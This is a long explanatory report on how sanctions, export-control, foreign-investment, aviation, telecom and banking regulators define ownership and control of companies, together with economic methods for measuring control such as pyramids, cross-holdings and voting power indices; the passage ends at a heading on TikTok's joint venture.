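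The law firm Davis Polk objects that OFAC had long accepted that a company was not blocked if blocked persons owned less than half of it, even if they controlled it. The firm understood the exception for sham transactions to cover only people who secretly kept their shares. In its view, the advisory and the recent penalties go further and treat an entity as blocked because a blocked person supplied the money and can influence decisions. It adds that rich people often put property in trust for their children for ordinary reasons. WilmerHale's *50 Percent is Not Enough* (2026) also concludes that the advisory needs to be reconciled with the older rule.

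OFAC can point out that its 2014 guidance already covered property interests "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". On that reading, there were always two questions: whether blocked persons own at least half of an entity, and whether a blocked person has an interest in a particular piece of property. The advisory does not have the force of law, and OFAC describes it as a supplement to the 50 percent rule.

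The GVA case gives Davis Polk's objection limited support, because GVA ignored the part of its legal advice that turned out to matter. The objection is stronger for people with less direct knowledge. In a settlement of December 2025, OFAC held a trust's fiduciary responsible because he should reasonably have known, partly from past dealings, that a blocked person was making decisions through a proxy. Davis Polk also complains that OFAC gives no examples of how a firm could clear up such suspicions. One sentence in the advisory does address this, stating that a sale between unrelated parties, at fair value and in a competitive market, tends to show a real transfer. That helps little with gifts to family trusts, where most of the difficult cases arise.

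### Tests that include control

The European Union and the United Kingdom have tested for control as well as ownership from the start. EU guidance treats a company as owned if sanctioned persons together hold 50 percent or more of it, and as controlled if, for example, a sanctioned person can appoint most of its board or exercise a dominant influence over it. Money paid to such a company is presumed to benefit the sanctioned person unless shown otherwise.

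The UK ownership threshold is more than 50 percent, so an equal joint venture falls outside it, as Steptoe's *OFAC and OFSI Publish First Joint Sanctions Compliance Guide* points out. According to DLA Piper (2026), OFAC's British counterpart, the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), generally does not aggregate the stakes of different sanctioned persons unless someone designed the structure to hide control.

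| Who owns the company | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sanctioned person with exactly 50 percent | Blocked | Not owned | Owned |
| Two unconnected sanctioned persons with 30 and 25 percent | Blocked | Generally not owned | Owned |
| One sanctioned person with 20 percent who directs it in practice | Not blocked on that ground alone | Controlled | Controlled |

The American test is thus stricter than the British one for some companies and more lenient for others.

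The British control test has proved difficult because it covers power that nobody has used. A sanctioned person controls a company if it is reasonable to expect that he could, if he chose, have it run as he wishes in most cases or in significant respects, by whatever means. English courts have disagreed about how far the test reaches. In *Mints v. PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the defendants argued that sanctioned officials controlled a Russian bank because the central bank owned almost all of it. The Court of Appeal did not need to decide the point, but it thought political office could be a means of control. It recognized that Vladimir Putin might then control every company in Russia, and thought that if this was absurd, the government should change the wording.

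The government responded the next month that it did not regard Putin as controlling the whole Russian economy merely because he was president. In *Litasco SA v. Der Mond Oil and Gas Africa SA* (2023), a buyer refused to pay the trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil, arguing that Putin controlled it. The High Court rejected this defence. It read the test as covering influence that someone already has, not influence they could acquire by, say, seizing the company. In *Hellard v. OJSC Rossiysky Kredit Bank* (2024), the same court divided control into four types: legal control, control in practice, the possibility of gaining legal control in future, and the possibility of gaining control in practice in future.

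The last type causes most of the trouble for banks and other firms that have to apply the test. OFSI's *Call for evidence on ownership and control in financial sanctions regulations* (2026) defends the broad wording as a way to stop people from hiding behind companies, trusts and proxies, but acknowledges complaints about the cost of judging control that nobody exercises. The call received 42 responses. O'Kane's *OFSI publishes insights from call for evidence on ownership and control* (2026) reports that problems arose most often with state-linked companies, politically connected people and trusts. Osborne Clarke's *Sanctions and export control* (2026) adds that firms paid for outside lawyers, delayed decisions or passed them to senior managers, and that they found existing legal concepts of control helpful for understanding the test but unreliable for applying it.

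Firms that bear these costs had a strong incentive to respond, so the answers are better evidence of where the test is hard to apply than of whether it is worth having. They provide little evidence of how much evasion the test prevents. The government has not changed the test, and Osborne Clarke describes the policy as under active review.

### The Affiliates Rule in export control

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the 50 percent approach from frozen property to exports. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. Previously, the restrictions covered a listed company and its branches, but not its legally distinct subsidiaries. A listed company could therefore order through a new subsidiary until BIS noticed and listed that subsidiary too.

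The Affiliates Rule was meant to close this gap. As BIS (2025) summarizes it, the restrictions automatically applied to any entity if one or more listed entities together owned at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly. Owners counted even if they were restricted only because of who owned them, so the restrictions could pass down a chain of ownership, as they do under OFAC's rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspended for One Year*, the rule also covered companies owned by firms on the Military End-User List and by certain people under financial sanctions.

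Supporters see extending the 50 percent rule to export restrictions as a simple fix. Registering a company is quick and cheap, while an agency needs time and evidence to list one, so an agency that has to name every subsidiary will always be behind. A rule based on ownership covers new subsidiaries from the day they exist. It also ends the inconsistency of requiring American firms to trace ownership for financial sanctions but letting them ignore it for most export restrictions.

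The rule required exporters to investigate their customers' ownership instead of just searching for a name. A seller of machine parts had to find out who owned its customer, who owned those owners, and whether several small stakes held by listed parties added up to 50 percent. If it knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not establish the percentage, it had to resolve the question or apply for a licence. Company registers in some countries do not show this information, and shareholdings change. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, advised companies to use the pause that followed to fill gaps in their ownership information. The rule made ownership no easier to discover, but moved the work from the agency to thousands of sellers, many of whom would be investigating the same customers.

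The rule was in force for six weeks, from September 29, 2025, until BIS suspended it for one year on November 10 as part of a trade deal with China. In return, China agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that restrictions on a listed company once again did not cover its legally distinct subsidiaries.

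The pause was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice in the Federal Register, extended it through January 10, 2027. The notice does not mention China, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce. On the day the notice appeared, China extended its suspension of several of its own measures, including export controls on 16 American entities, by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

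BIS suspended the rule, and later extended the suspension, without finding that the ownership test had caught the wrong companies. The rule had been in effect for six weeks, which was probably too short a time to find out. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule when it extended the suspension, and has left them for future rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will return in its original form in January 2027.

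## Measuring control when it departs from ownership

Someone who owns a fifth of a company usually gets a fifth of its dividends but may have much more or much less than a fifth of the control. Economists distinguish a shareholder's cash-flow rights, the claim on profits, from the voting rights that give control. When these rights diverge, an ownership test such as the American sanctions rule can miss a controller. *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity* (Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis, 2000) shows that dual-class shares, pyramids and cross-holdings each let a shareholder keep secure control with as small a share of the cash-flow rights as she likes.

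### Control with a small stake

A company with dual-class shares gives some shares more votes than others. Suppose a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, and hers carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. She has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53 percent, with a tenth of the equity. In Sweden, the Wallenberg family's holding company had about 95 percent of the votes in the appliance maker Electrolux with less than 7 percent of the equity. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019) warn in *The Perils of Small Minority Controllers* that such controllers can stay in charge with less than 5 percent of the equity.

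A pyramid can separate control from ownership with only one class of shares. The controller owns half of one company, which owns half of the next, and so on down to the company with the real assets. If 50 percent is enough for control at each level, she controls all n companies in the pyramid but has a right to only 0.5ⁿ of the last one's cash flow. That is 12.5 percent with three companies and about 3 percent with five. If the bottom company in a three-company pyramid is worth $800 million and the others own nothing else, her stake is worth $100 million and outside investors hold the other $700 million.

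In a cross-holding, companies own shares in each other. Suppose a family owns 12 percent of each of two companies, and each company owns 40 percent of the other. The family can cast 52 percent of the votes in both, although its control of each company depends on its control of the other. Its share of the cash flow is 20 percent, given by s / (1 − h), where s is its direct stake (0.12) and h is the cross-holding (0.40). The divisor is 1 − h because the family and other outside shareholders together own only that fraction of each company.

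A controller with few cash-flow rights has less to lose when she runs the company for her own benefit. She might have to choose between two projects, the less valuable of which gives her an extra private benefit of B, perhaps through contracts with another of her businesses. If her share of the cash flow is α, she prefers the less valuable project whenever the difference in value is below B(1 − α)/α. In an example from Bebchuk and colleagues, B is 3 percent of a project's value. A controller with half the cash flow then rejects the better project if its advantage is below 3 percent, while one with a tenth rejects it if its advantage is below 27 percent.

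In *Disentangling the Incentive and Entrenchment Effects of Large Shareholdings*, Claessens, Djankov and colleagues (2002) studied 1,301 listed companies in eight East Asian economies. Consistent with this reasoning, companies were worth more when their largest shareholder had rights to a larger share of the cash flow, and less when that shareholder's control rights exceeded that share. This is a correlation, and companies with such structures may differ in other ways too.

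### Tracing control down a chain

To work out who controls a company at the bottom of an ownership chain, researchers have to combine the stakes at each link into a single percentage. In the mid-1990s the family of the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing owned 35 percent of Cheung Kong, which controlled 43.9 percent of Hutchison Whampoa. The family's share of Hutchison Whampoa depends heavily on how the two percentages are combined.

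| Method | Li family's share | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stakes | 15.4 percent | Control shrinks along the chain as dividends do |
| Take the weakest link | 35 percent | The smallest stake in the chain limits the holder's power |
| Count the last stake in full if every earlier one exceeds 20 percent | 43.9 percent | A stake above 20 percent is enough to direct a company |
| Require 50 percent at every link | 0 | Nobody controls a company with less than half |

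Multiplying the stakes at each layer gives the correct share of the profits but a misleading measure of control, because the result falls with every layer even if the person at the top can choose every board. Section 318 of the US tax code multiplies stakes, so it would attribute only 12.5 percent of the bottom company in a three-layer pyramid to the person who runs it.

Claessens, Djankov and Lang (2000), in *The separation of ownership and control in East Asian Corporations*, measured voting rights by the weakest link, the smallest stake in a chain of ownership. Carney, Child and colleagues (2021), in *The dynamism of partially state-owned enterprises in East Asia*, adopt the same rule. In their example, a state owns 23 percent of a company that owns 11 percent of a second company, so the state has 11 percent of the votes in the second. If the state also owns half of a third company that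 owns 5 percent of the second, its total is 16 percent.

The weakest-link rule ignores the order of the stakes. Someone who owns 23 percent of a company with an 11 percent stake in another gets 11 percent, and so does someone who owns 11 percent of a company with a 23 percent stake in another. Yet a 23 percent shareholder may well decide how the first company votes all its shares in the second, while an 11 percent shareholder may have no say.

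In *Corporate Ownership Around the World*, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1998) set the threshold at 20 percent because they thought this was usually enough for effective control. The sanctions rule has the same form, with a threshold of 50 percent.

### When companies own each other

Cross-holdings form loops, so a chain through them never ends. In the two-company example, the family owns 12 percent of the first company directly. It owns another 4.8 percent through the second company (40 percent of 12), then 1.92 percent from another pass around the loop, and so on. These amounts add up to 20 percent, the same figure as before.

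The matrix method does this sum for any number of companies at once. Let W be a table in which each entry is one owner's direct stake in one company. Then W² contains the stakes that run through one intermediary, W³ those that run through two, and the total is

W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, trace this approach to work published in 1989. Like simple multiplication, it assumes that control divides in proportion to shares, and therefore gives the family 20 percent of companies in which it has 52 percent of the votes. Researchers can instead fill the table with estimates of control, for example by giving 100 percent to any majority shareholder and nothing to the others.

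Loops also cause double counting. In the same example, the formula credits each company with 47.6 percent of the other, though it owns only 40, and with 19 percent of itself. Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011), in *The network of global corporate control*, point out that the formula can also overstate the control of a shareholder outside the loop. Suppose company A owns all of company B, B owns 99 percent of A, and an outsider owns the other 1 percent of A. The formula assigns both companies entirely to the outsider. She is the only person outside the loop who can receive its profits, but B can outvote her 99 to 1 in A.

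To correct this, Vitali and colleagues removed the links that led back to a company before calculating what it controlled. They then treated the companies in a loop separately from the shareholders above them, so that value would not keep circulating and accumulate at the top.

### Who can swing a vote

None of these methods properly accounts for how the remaining shares are distributed. A 30 percent holder may dominate a company if nobody else owns more than 1 percent, but can do little against a single holder with the other 70 percent. Voting power indices, which come from game theory, measure how often a shareholder's votes decide the outcome.

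The best known is the Shapley-Shubik index of 1954. Imagine that shareholders join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has a majority. The one whose votes complete the majority is pivotal, and a shareholder's index is the share of all possible orders in which that shareholder is pivotal. With n shareholders, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!,

where the sum runs over every group S that loses without shareholder i and wins with i, and |S| is the number of members in the group.

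If three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 percent of the shares, none has a majority alone but any two do, so the second to join a coalition is always pivotal. Each comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has an index of one third, and the holder of 2 percent has as much power on this measure as either holder of 49 percent.

Suppose one shareholder has 40 percent of the votes and thousands of tiny shareholders split the other 60. When the large shareholder joins, the small ones already in the coalition may hold anything from 0 to 60 percent, with every amount equally likely. The large shareholder is pivotal if they hold between 10 and 50 percent, which is 40 of the 60 points, so its index is two thirds. In general, a holder with a fraction a of the votes, up to one half, has an index of a / (1 − a) against many tiny shareholders. A 20 percent stake gives 25 percent of the power,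 and a 30 percent stake gives 43 percent.

These results depend on everyone voting. Many small shareholders do not vote, and if only half do, the 40 percent holder has 40 of the 70 votes cast and wins alone. The index also treats all orders as equally likely, which assumes that no shareholder is more inclined to side with one shareholder than with another.

Other measures can give very different results. The Banzhaf index ignores the order and counts the groups in which a shareholder's votes are decisive. If one shareholder has 40 percent of the votes and thousands of tiny shareholders have the rest, almost every group of the tiny shareholders contains about half of them, with about 30 percent of the votes. The 40 percent holder is therefore decisive nearly every time, and the index is close to 100 percent instead of 67. Vitali and colleagues also tested a "relative" measure, which divides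 the square of each stake by the sum of the squares. For holdings of 49, 49 and 2 percent, it gives the two large shareholders almost half of the control each and the small one less than a tenth of a percent. That is about right if the large shareholders always agree, but the small one decides everything if they always disagree.

For attribution, the most serious weakness of an index is that whoever calculates it must already know who votes together. The investor who faces a 30 percent cap has placed 15 percent each with her sister, a company and a friend. If the other 55 percent belongs to many tiny holders and the three helpers vote independently, each has an index of about 16 percent, for a total of 49 percent. If they vote as one bloc, the index is 82 percent. The calculation shows how much she gains from coordinating them, but an authority still has to prove that she coordinates them.

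*Backbone of complex networks of corporations* (2009) reports that power indices never gained wide acceptance for shareholder voting because of computational, conceptual and consistency problems. *α-Indirect Control in Onion-like Networks* (2021) reports that these indices handle ownership loops badly, but describes them as a consistent way to account for how direct shareholders' votes combine.

Some researchers now combine the indices with chains of ownership. To calculate the network power index, a computer puts shareholders in random order, treats the pivotal ones as controllers, and traces their control down to the companies below, then averages the results over many repetitions. A related measure, network power flow, also credits intermediaries that pass control along. *Financial Intermediaries and Capital Centralization in Global FDI* (2026) applies both measures to the networks behind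 foreign direct investment.

### What the ownership studies found

A 1932 book by Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described the typical large American corporation as having scattered shareholders and powerful managers. La Porta and colleagues tested that description on the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. They traced each chain of ownership upwards until they reached a family, a state or a company with no controlling owner. When 20 percent of the votes counted as control, only 36 percent of the companies were widely held, meaning they had no controlling shareholder. Families controlled 30 percent and states 18 percent. Of the companies with a controlling owner, 26 percent belonged to a pyramid. Unequal voting rights mattered less, since an investor typically needed 18.6 percent of a company's capital to get 20 percent of its votes.

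Later studies covered more companies and found that control was also common elsewhere. Claessens and colleagues studied 2,980 companies in nine East Asian countries and found that more than two thirds had a single controlling shareholder. Faccio and Lang (2002) studied 5,232 companies in 13 Western European countries. In nine of those countries, the 15 largest family groups controlled more than 20 percent of listed companies' assets.

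*Corporate Control Around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2019; final version 2020) extended the work to about 42,700 listed companies in 127 countries between 2004 and 2012. It measured control using both a 20 percent cutoff and a method based on the Shapley-Shubik index. Controlled companies were most common in countries with French-style civil law and least common in common-law countries. More than 80 percent of companies without a controller still had at least one shareholder with over 5 percent of the votes, so simply dividing companies into controlled and widely held seems rather crude.

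Vitali and colleagues took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database and calculated how much of the companies' combined revenue each shareholder controlled. Their main measure used a 50 percent ownership threshold for control. They found that 737 shareholders held 80 percent of the control. A core of 147 corporations, closely linked by cross-holdings, held nearly 40 percent, and three quarters of the core were financial firms. The two other measures of control they tried showed similar concentration.

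They called the core a "super-entity", which goes further than their evidence because their figures measure the influence shareholders could have, not how they used it. Companies that own shares in each other can still compete or vote against each other, and the authors acknowledged that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc. They also noted a theoretical argument that financial institutions generally do not buy shares to exert control, though they cited evidence against it.

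Ownership data also go out of date. Carney and colleagues followed 238 large East Asian companies from 1997 to 2012 and counted 228 changes of at least 5 percent in state holdings. They had no usable data for 824 of the 3,808 company-years they wanted to study, partly because annual reports were missing. They also excluded companies in which trusts or nominees held more shares than the largest known shareholder did. Excluding these companies keeps guesses out of the data, but it also removes the cases where someone is most likely to be hiding control.

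Researchers risk the same two errors as regulators when they decide whose shares to add together. La Porta and colleagues assumed that every family votes as one. Aminadav and Papaioannou sorted 63,839 individual shareholders into 20,334 families, partly by matching names, and acknowledged the risk of combining relatives who were in dispute. If they had not combined relatives, they would have missed companies that relatives controlled together.

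### How the threshold changes the answer

La Porta and colleagues repeated their count with a threshold of 10 percent and with a second sample of medium-sized companies, worth about $500 million each.

| Threshold | Large companies that were widely held | Medium-sized companies that were widely held |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 36 percent | 24 percent |
| 10 percent | 24 percent | 11 percent |

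The effect varied greatly between countries. In the United States, 80 percent of the large companies were widely held at either threshold. In Japan, the figure fell from 90 to 50 percent at the lower threshold, because groups of allied companies together often held between 10 and 20 percent of a company's shares. Four members of the Mitsui group, for example, together held 12.1 percent of Toyota.

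The higher threshold produced some implausible results. Peter Munk, the founder, chairman and chief executive of the Canadian mining company Barrick Gold, had 79.7 percent of the votes in a holding company that owned 16.3 percent of Barrick. La Porta and colleagues accepted that Munk evidently controlled Barrick, but their 20 percent rule classified the company as widely held. A lower threshold catches such cases but also treats more passive investors as controllers. In a company whose other shareholders are all tiny, a 10 percent stake has a Shapley-Shubik index of only 11 percent.

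The choice of method can change the answer even at the same threshold. On the figures that La Porta and colleagues used, Lee Kun-Hee, head of the Samsung group, controlled 8.3 percent of Samsung Electronics directly. He also controlled 15 percent of Samsung Life, which held 8.7 percent of Samsung Electronics, and 14.1 percent of Cheil Jedang, which held 3.2 percent. Multiplying the stakes along each chain and adding his direct stake gives about 10 percent. The weakest-link rule gives 20.2 percent, just enough to count as control at the 20 percent threshold. Under the 20 percent chain rule, neither indirect holding counts, so Samsung Electronics is classed as widely held.

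### One share with 50.1 percent of the votes

Dual-class shares have become much more common in the United States since these studies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 41 percent of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years. The AI company Anthropic, which filed to go public on October 26, 2026, plans to have five classes.

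Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers the public Class A shares with one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold the only Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally. Issuing more stock cannot dilute its voting power. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Neither the Class F nor the Class T share has economic rights, and the trustees have no financial interest in the company.

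A test based on cash flow would assign no control to the Class F share. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company. On these figures, the founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with about 2 percent of the company and the same 50.1 percent of the votes.

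The Shapley-Shubik index gives the opposite result. On any question decided by a simple majority of the general vote, the founders' company has all the power and public shareholders have none, however many shares they buy. The filing includes an explicit warning to Class A holders about this. The public's votes do matter if most of the founders cannot agree, because the Class F votes are then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. An index calculated from the percentages alone would not account for this rule.

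A single controller is harder to identify at Anthropic. The trust controls the company if control means having enough votes to elect most of the board, but the founders control most other shareholder votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company in practice and notes that they can overrule the trust if employees support them. Employees will have their own class of shares, with votes on only a few matters.

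The balance could also shift without a sale of shares. The Class F share disappears if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

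## Foreign control tests for investment, airlines and telecom licences

A foreign investor with few votes can direct a company through a veto, a loan or a licence. American regulators limit foreign control of sensitive businesses, airlines and telecom networks, and in each field they consider both the percentage that foreigners hold and who has the power to make decisions.

### Power that nobody has used

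The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. The eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a business, whether or not anyone exercises it, and sets no minimum stake. Such matters include selling the main assets, closing a plant, ending significant contracts and appointing senior managers. The power can come from a majority or "dominant minority" of the votes, board seats, a contract or an informal arrangement to act in concert.

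The regulation gives examples in which a foreign company buys shares in an American one.

| Stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 percent | Can end the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9 percent | Can veto important decisions, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13 percent | One of seven board seats and the standard minority protections | No |
| 20 percent | Two minority protections and an irrevocable promise to stay passive | No |

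A voting power index, which considers only votes, would tend to rank these investors the other way round.

Under CFIUS's rules, six minority protections do not count as control by themselves. An investor may block a sale of substantially all the company's assets or a voluntary bankruptcy. It may also block contracts between the company and its majority investors, and guarantees of those investors' debts. It may buy new shares to avoid dilution, protect the existing rights of its class of stock, and veto changes to the company's charter on any of these matters. These rights help a small investor stop the majority from taking the company's value, but they do not let the small investor run the business. CFIUS decides case by case whether other protections also fall short of control.

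In two more examples, an American owns half of a company and five unrelated foreign investors own 10 percent each. The five control the company in the example where they have an informal arrangement to vote together, but not in the one where they have no such arrangement. With half the votes, they could block the American but not outvote him. The Tax Court treated such blocking power as a sign that Controls Company of America had lost control of its Swiss subsidiary, but under the CFIUS definition several investors can control the same business at once.

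CFIUS also exempts stakes of 10 percent or less from its control review, but only if the investor holds them solely as a passive investment. The exemption would not cover the investors with 7 and 9 percent in the table, because their extra rights mean their investments are not passive.

In 2018 Congress let CFIUS review some investments that give the investor no control. According to the law firm Proskauer, the implementing rules took effect in February 2020. They apply to American businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The Treasury Department describes the trigger as specified access to a business's information, rights in the business, or involvement in its substantive decisions. CFIUS can therefore examine a small investor who gets a board seat or sees technical secrets without proving that the investor could direct the business,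 though the drawback is that more investors without control face a review.

### Virgin America's citizenship

An American airline must be a US citizen, which means that its president and at least two thirds of its directors and managing officers must be citizens, citizens must own or control at least 75 percent of the votes, and the airline must be under the "actual control" of citizens. Virgin America, which applied for a licence in December 2005, appeared to meet the numerical requirements exactly. VAI Partners, an American investment company, held 75 percent of the votes. Two executives of Richard Branson's Virgin Group, which is British, and one of the group's companies held the other 25 percent.

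The Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2006) provisionally refused the licence. The department first traced VAI's owners, which were mostly hedge fund vehicles funded through Cayman Islands companies or partnerships with foreign members. It normally applies the citizenship definition to each layer of ownership, and it treats a limited partnership as foreign if even one partner is foreign. VAI and its entire 75 percent stake therefore counted as foreign.

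The department sometimes multiplies the stakes along the chain instead. If a fund with 2 percent foreign money owns 75 percent of an airline, multiplying adds only 1.5 percentage points to the foreign share, while treating the fund as foreign adds 75. But the department reserves multiplication for cases where the foreign investors are passive and widely scattered. It thought Branson's group was neither, so its view of Virgin's influence changed how it counted other investors' shares.

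The airline passed the test for directors and officers. Its chief executive, Fred Reid, was American, and VAI chose six of the nine voting directors. Under the actual control test, however, the department considered that Branson had appointed Reid in 2004, more than a year before the American investors arrived. Virgin had also negotiated the aircraft leases, which the airline later adopted almost unchanged. It had lent about $131.9 million when VAI had invested only $10 million, and VAI's investors could sell their shares to Virgin in some circumstances, so they risked little. The department thought this suggested that Virgin had brought them in to create an impression of American citizenship.

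The licence to use the Virgin name mattered most. It restricted the airline's commercial decisions so much that the department did not regard the airline as an independent carrier. The department accepted that a US airline could operate under a foreign brand, provided the airline could survive without the brand.

Virgin America then offered extensive changes, and the Department of Transportation's *Order to Show Cause* (2007) added more.

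| Source of influence | Required change |
|---|---|
| Chief executive chosen by Branson | Replace him with an American who has no past link to Virgin |
| Three Virgin directors | Reduce them to two, and end Virgin's right to a seat on the pay committee |
| 25 percent of the votes | Put them in a trust whose trustee needs the approval of the American directors |
| Vetoes in loans and other agreements | Remove them |
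| Brand licence | Let the airline operate without the Virgin name and without paying royalties when it does |
| Foreign investors in the hedge funds | Exclude them from any interest in the airline |

If the American directors saw a conflict between Virgin and the other shareholders, the trustee had to vote Virgin's shares in the same proportions as everyone else's. The Department of Transportation's *Final Order* (2007), issued in May, confirmed these conditions and gave the airline six months to replace Reid.

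Virgin kept some influence. Its loans to the airline had reached about $230 million by January 2007, although the airline planned to repay most of them before it received its licence. The department held that a large debt did not in itself give the lender control once the lender had no vetoes. VAI's investors kept their right to sell to Virgin. The brand licence still barred flights above 85,000 feet, where Branson planned a space tourism business, but the department did not find this restriction unduly onerous.

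A company that depends on one lender has good reason to consider the lender's wishes, whether or not the lender has a veto. But a regulator can read a contract and order changes to it, but it can hardly check whether managers still feel loyal to the person who hired them. The department also had to weigh the fact that Virgin America's main opponents included American, Continental, Delta and US Airways, which had a commercial interest in keeping out a new competitor.

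The department later reviewed the airline again and still found it to be American. According to PhocusWire's *Virgin America still a citizen and CEO Cush gets a board seat*, the airline raised new money outside the Virgin Group and gave its new chief executive a board seat, so that US citizens held seven of the nine seats. Cranky Flier's *DOT Says Virgin America is a US Citizen* adds that the new investors could not be guaranteed a return, because a guarantee would have made their shares resemble a loan.

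### Who runs a telecom licence

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issues radio and telecom licences. Foreigners may own up to 20 percent of a broadcaster or telephone company that holds a radio licence, or up to 25 percent of its controlling US parent, and companies can ask the FCC to approve more (Mayer Brown, 2026). A foreign investor who wants 24 percent can therefore stay within the limits by buying into the parent instead of the licensee.

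These percentages do not settle who runs the licensed business. For that the FCC has long used six questions from *Intermountain Microwave*, a decision of 1963:

- Does the licensee have unrestricted use of the facilities and equipment?
- Who controls daily operations?
- Who makes policy decisions, including decisions about applications to the FCC?
- Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff?
- Who pays the expenses and financing costs?
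- Who receives the revenue and profits?

An investigator can answer most of these questions from payrolls, bank records and correspondence, and the answers can expose a manager who runs a station without owning any shares. The questions are less useful when an investor has a veto but has not yet used it, which is the kind of power that the CFIUS definition was written to include.

The FCC has added a stricter test for control by "foreign adversaries", which include the governments of China and Russia. In August 2025 it adopted a presumption that applicants under such control are unfit to hold a licence to land a submarine cable in the United States. The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) applies the same definition of control to a wide range of licences, but requires disclosure instead of barring the applicant.

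Much of the FCC's definition matches the wording of the CFIUS definition, including "dominant minority", but the FCC sets the threshold for a dominant minority at 10 percent of the votes or the equity. If a company from an adversary country owns 10 percent of a licensee, the FCC treats it as having control. A licensee that disagrees must still declare the control and then disprove it with clear and convincing evidence. A passive investor with exactly 10 percent could therefore be exempt from CFIUS's control review while the FCC still treats it as having control.

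Broadcasters wanted the threshold to be either high enough to indicate real control or 5 percent, the level at which they already report voting stakes. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also wanted 5 percent, for security reasons. The FCC kept 10 percent as a compromise between security and cost. A low threshold does less harm here than in the cable rule, because a licensee wrongly presumed to be under foreign control does not lose its licence on that ground alone, though it has to file more paperwork and may suffer bad publicity. The rule took effect on June 9, 2026, but the main filing duties depend on a later compliance date, according to Mondaq's *FCC Finalizes Broad Foreign Adversary Control Reporting Rules for FCC Regulatees* (2026).

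### The Federal Reserve's graduated presumptions

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has tried to make its judgements about control more predictable. A company that controls a bank comes under the Fed's supervision and faces limits on its other business. A company automatically has control if it holds 25 percent of any class of the bank's voting shares or can elect most of its board. A 25 percent stake like Virgin's, which aviation law allows, would therefore count as control under banking law. The law also covers anyone with a "controlling influence", a standard that has caused substantial uncertainty, according to Covington's *The Federal Reserve’s Final Control Rule* (2020).

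In 2020 the Federal Reserve tied this standard to bands of voting shares. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 225.32 Rebuttable presumptions of control of a company* (2021) lists relationships that create a presumption of control in each band. Some of them are:

| Relationship with the company | 5 to 9.99 percent of votes | 10 to 14.99 percent | 15 to 24.99 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its revenue or expenses that comes from business with the investor | 10 percent or more | 5 percent or more | 2 percent or more |
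| Senior managers who also work for the investor or sit on its board | Two or more | Two or more | One or more |
| Share of board seats | 25 percent or more | 25 percent or more | 25 percent or more |
| Investor's representative chairs the board | No presumption | No presumption | Presumed control |

An investor with 5 percent or more is also presumed to have control if it has a contractual right that restricts the company's major decisions, so the investors with 7 and 9 percent in the CFIUS examples would probably be presumed to have control. An investor with a third of the total equity is presumed to have control even if it has few votes. The same presumption applies to an investor that includes the company in its consolidated accounts, which accounting rules may require when the investor has both power over the company and exposure to its gains and losses.

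Under these bands, a small change in shareholding can determine whether control is presumed. Suppose a bank holds 99 of a payment company's 1,000 voting shares, or 9.9 percent, and provides 6 percent of the company's revenue. The bank is not presumed to have control. If the company then buys back 10 shares from other holders, the bank holds 99 of 990, or exactly 10 percent, and is presumed to have control although it has done nothing.

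Investors can check most arrangements in advance against the Federal Reserve's table of presumptions. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Control Regulations* expected the rule to end most individually negotiated promises to stay passive. Shearman & Sterling's *Federal Reserve Board Adopts Final Control Regulation* (2020), however, expected consultation with the Federal Reserve's staff to continue. An investor can rebut a presumption, and the Federal Reserve can find control on facts outside the table. But an investor with less than 10 percent and none of the listed relationships is presumed not to have control.

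### TikTok's joint venture

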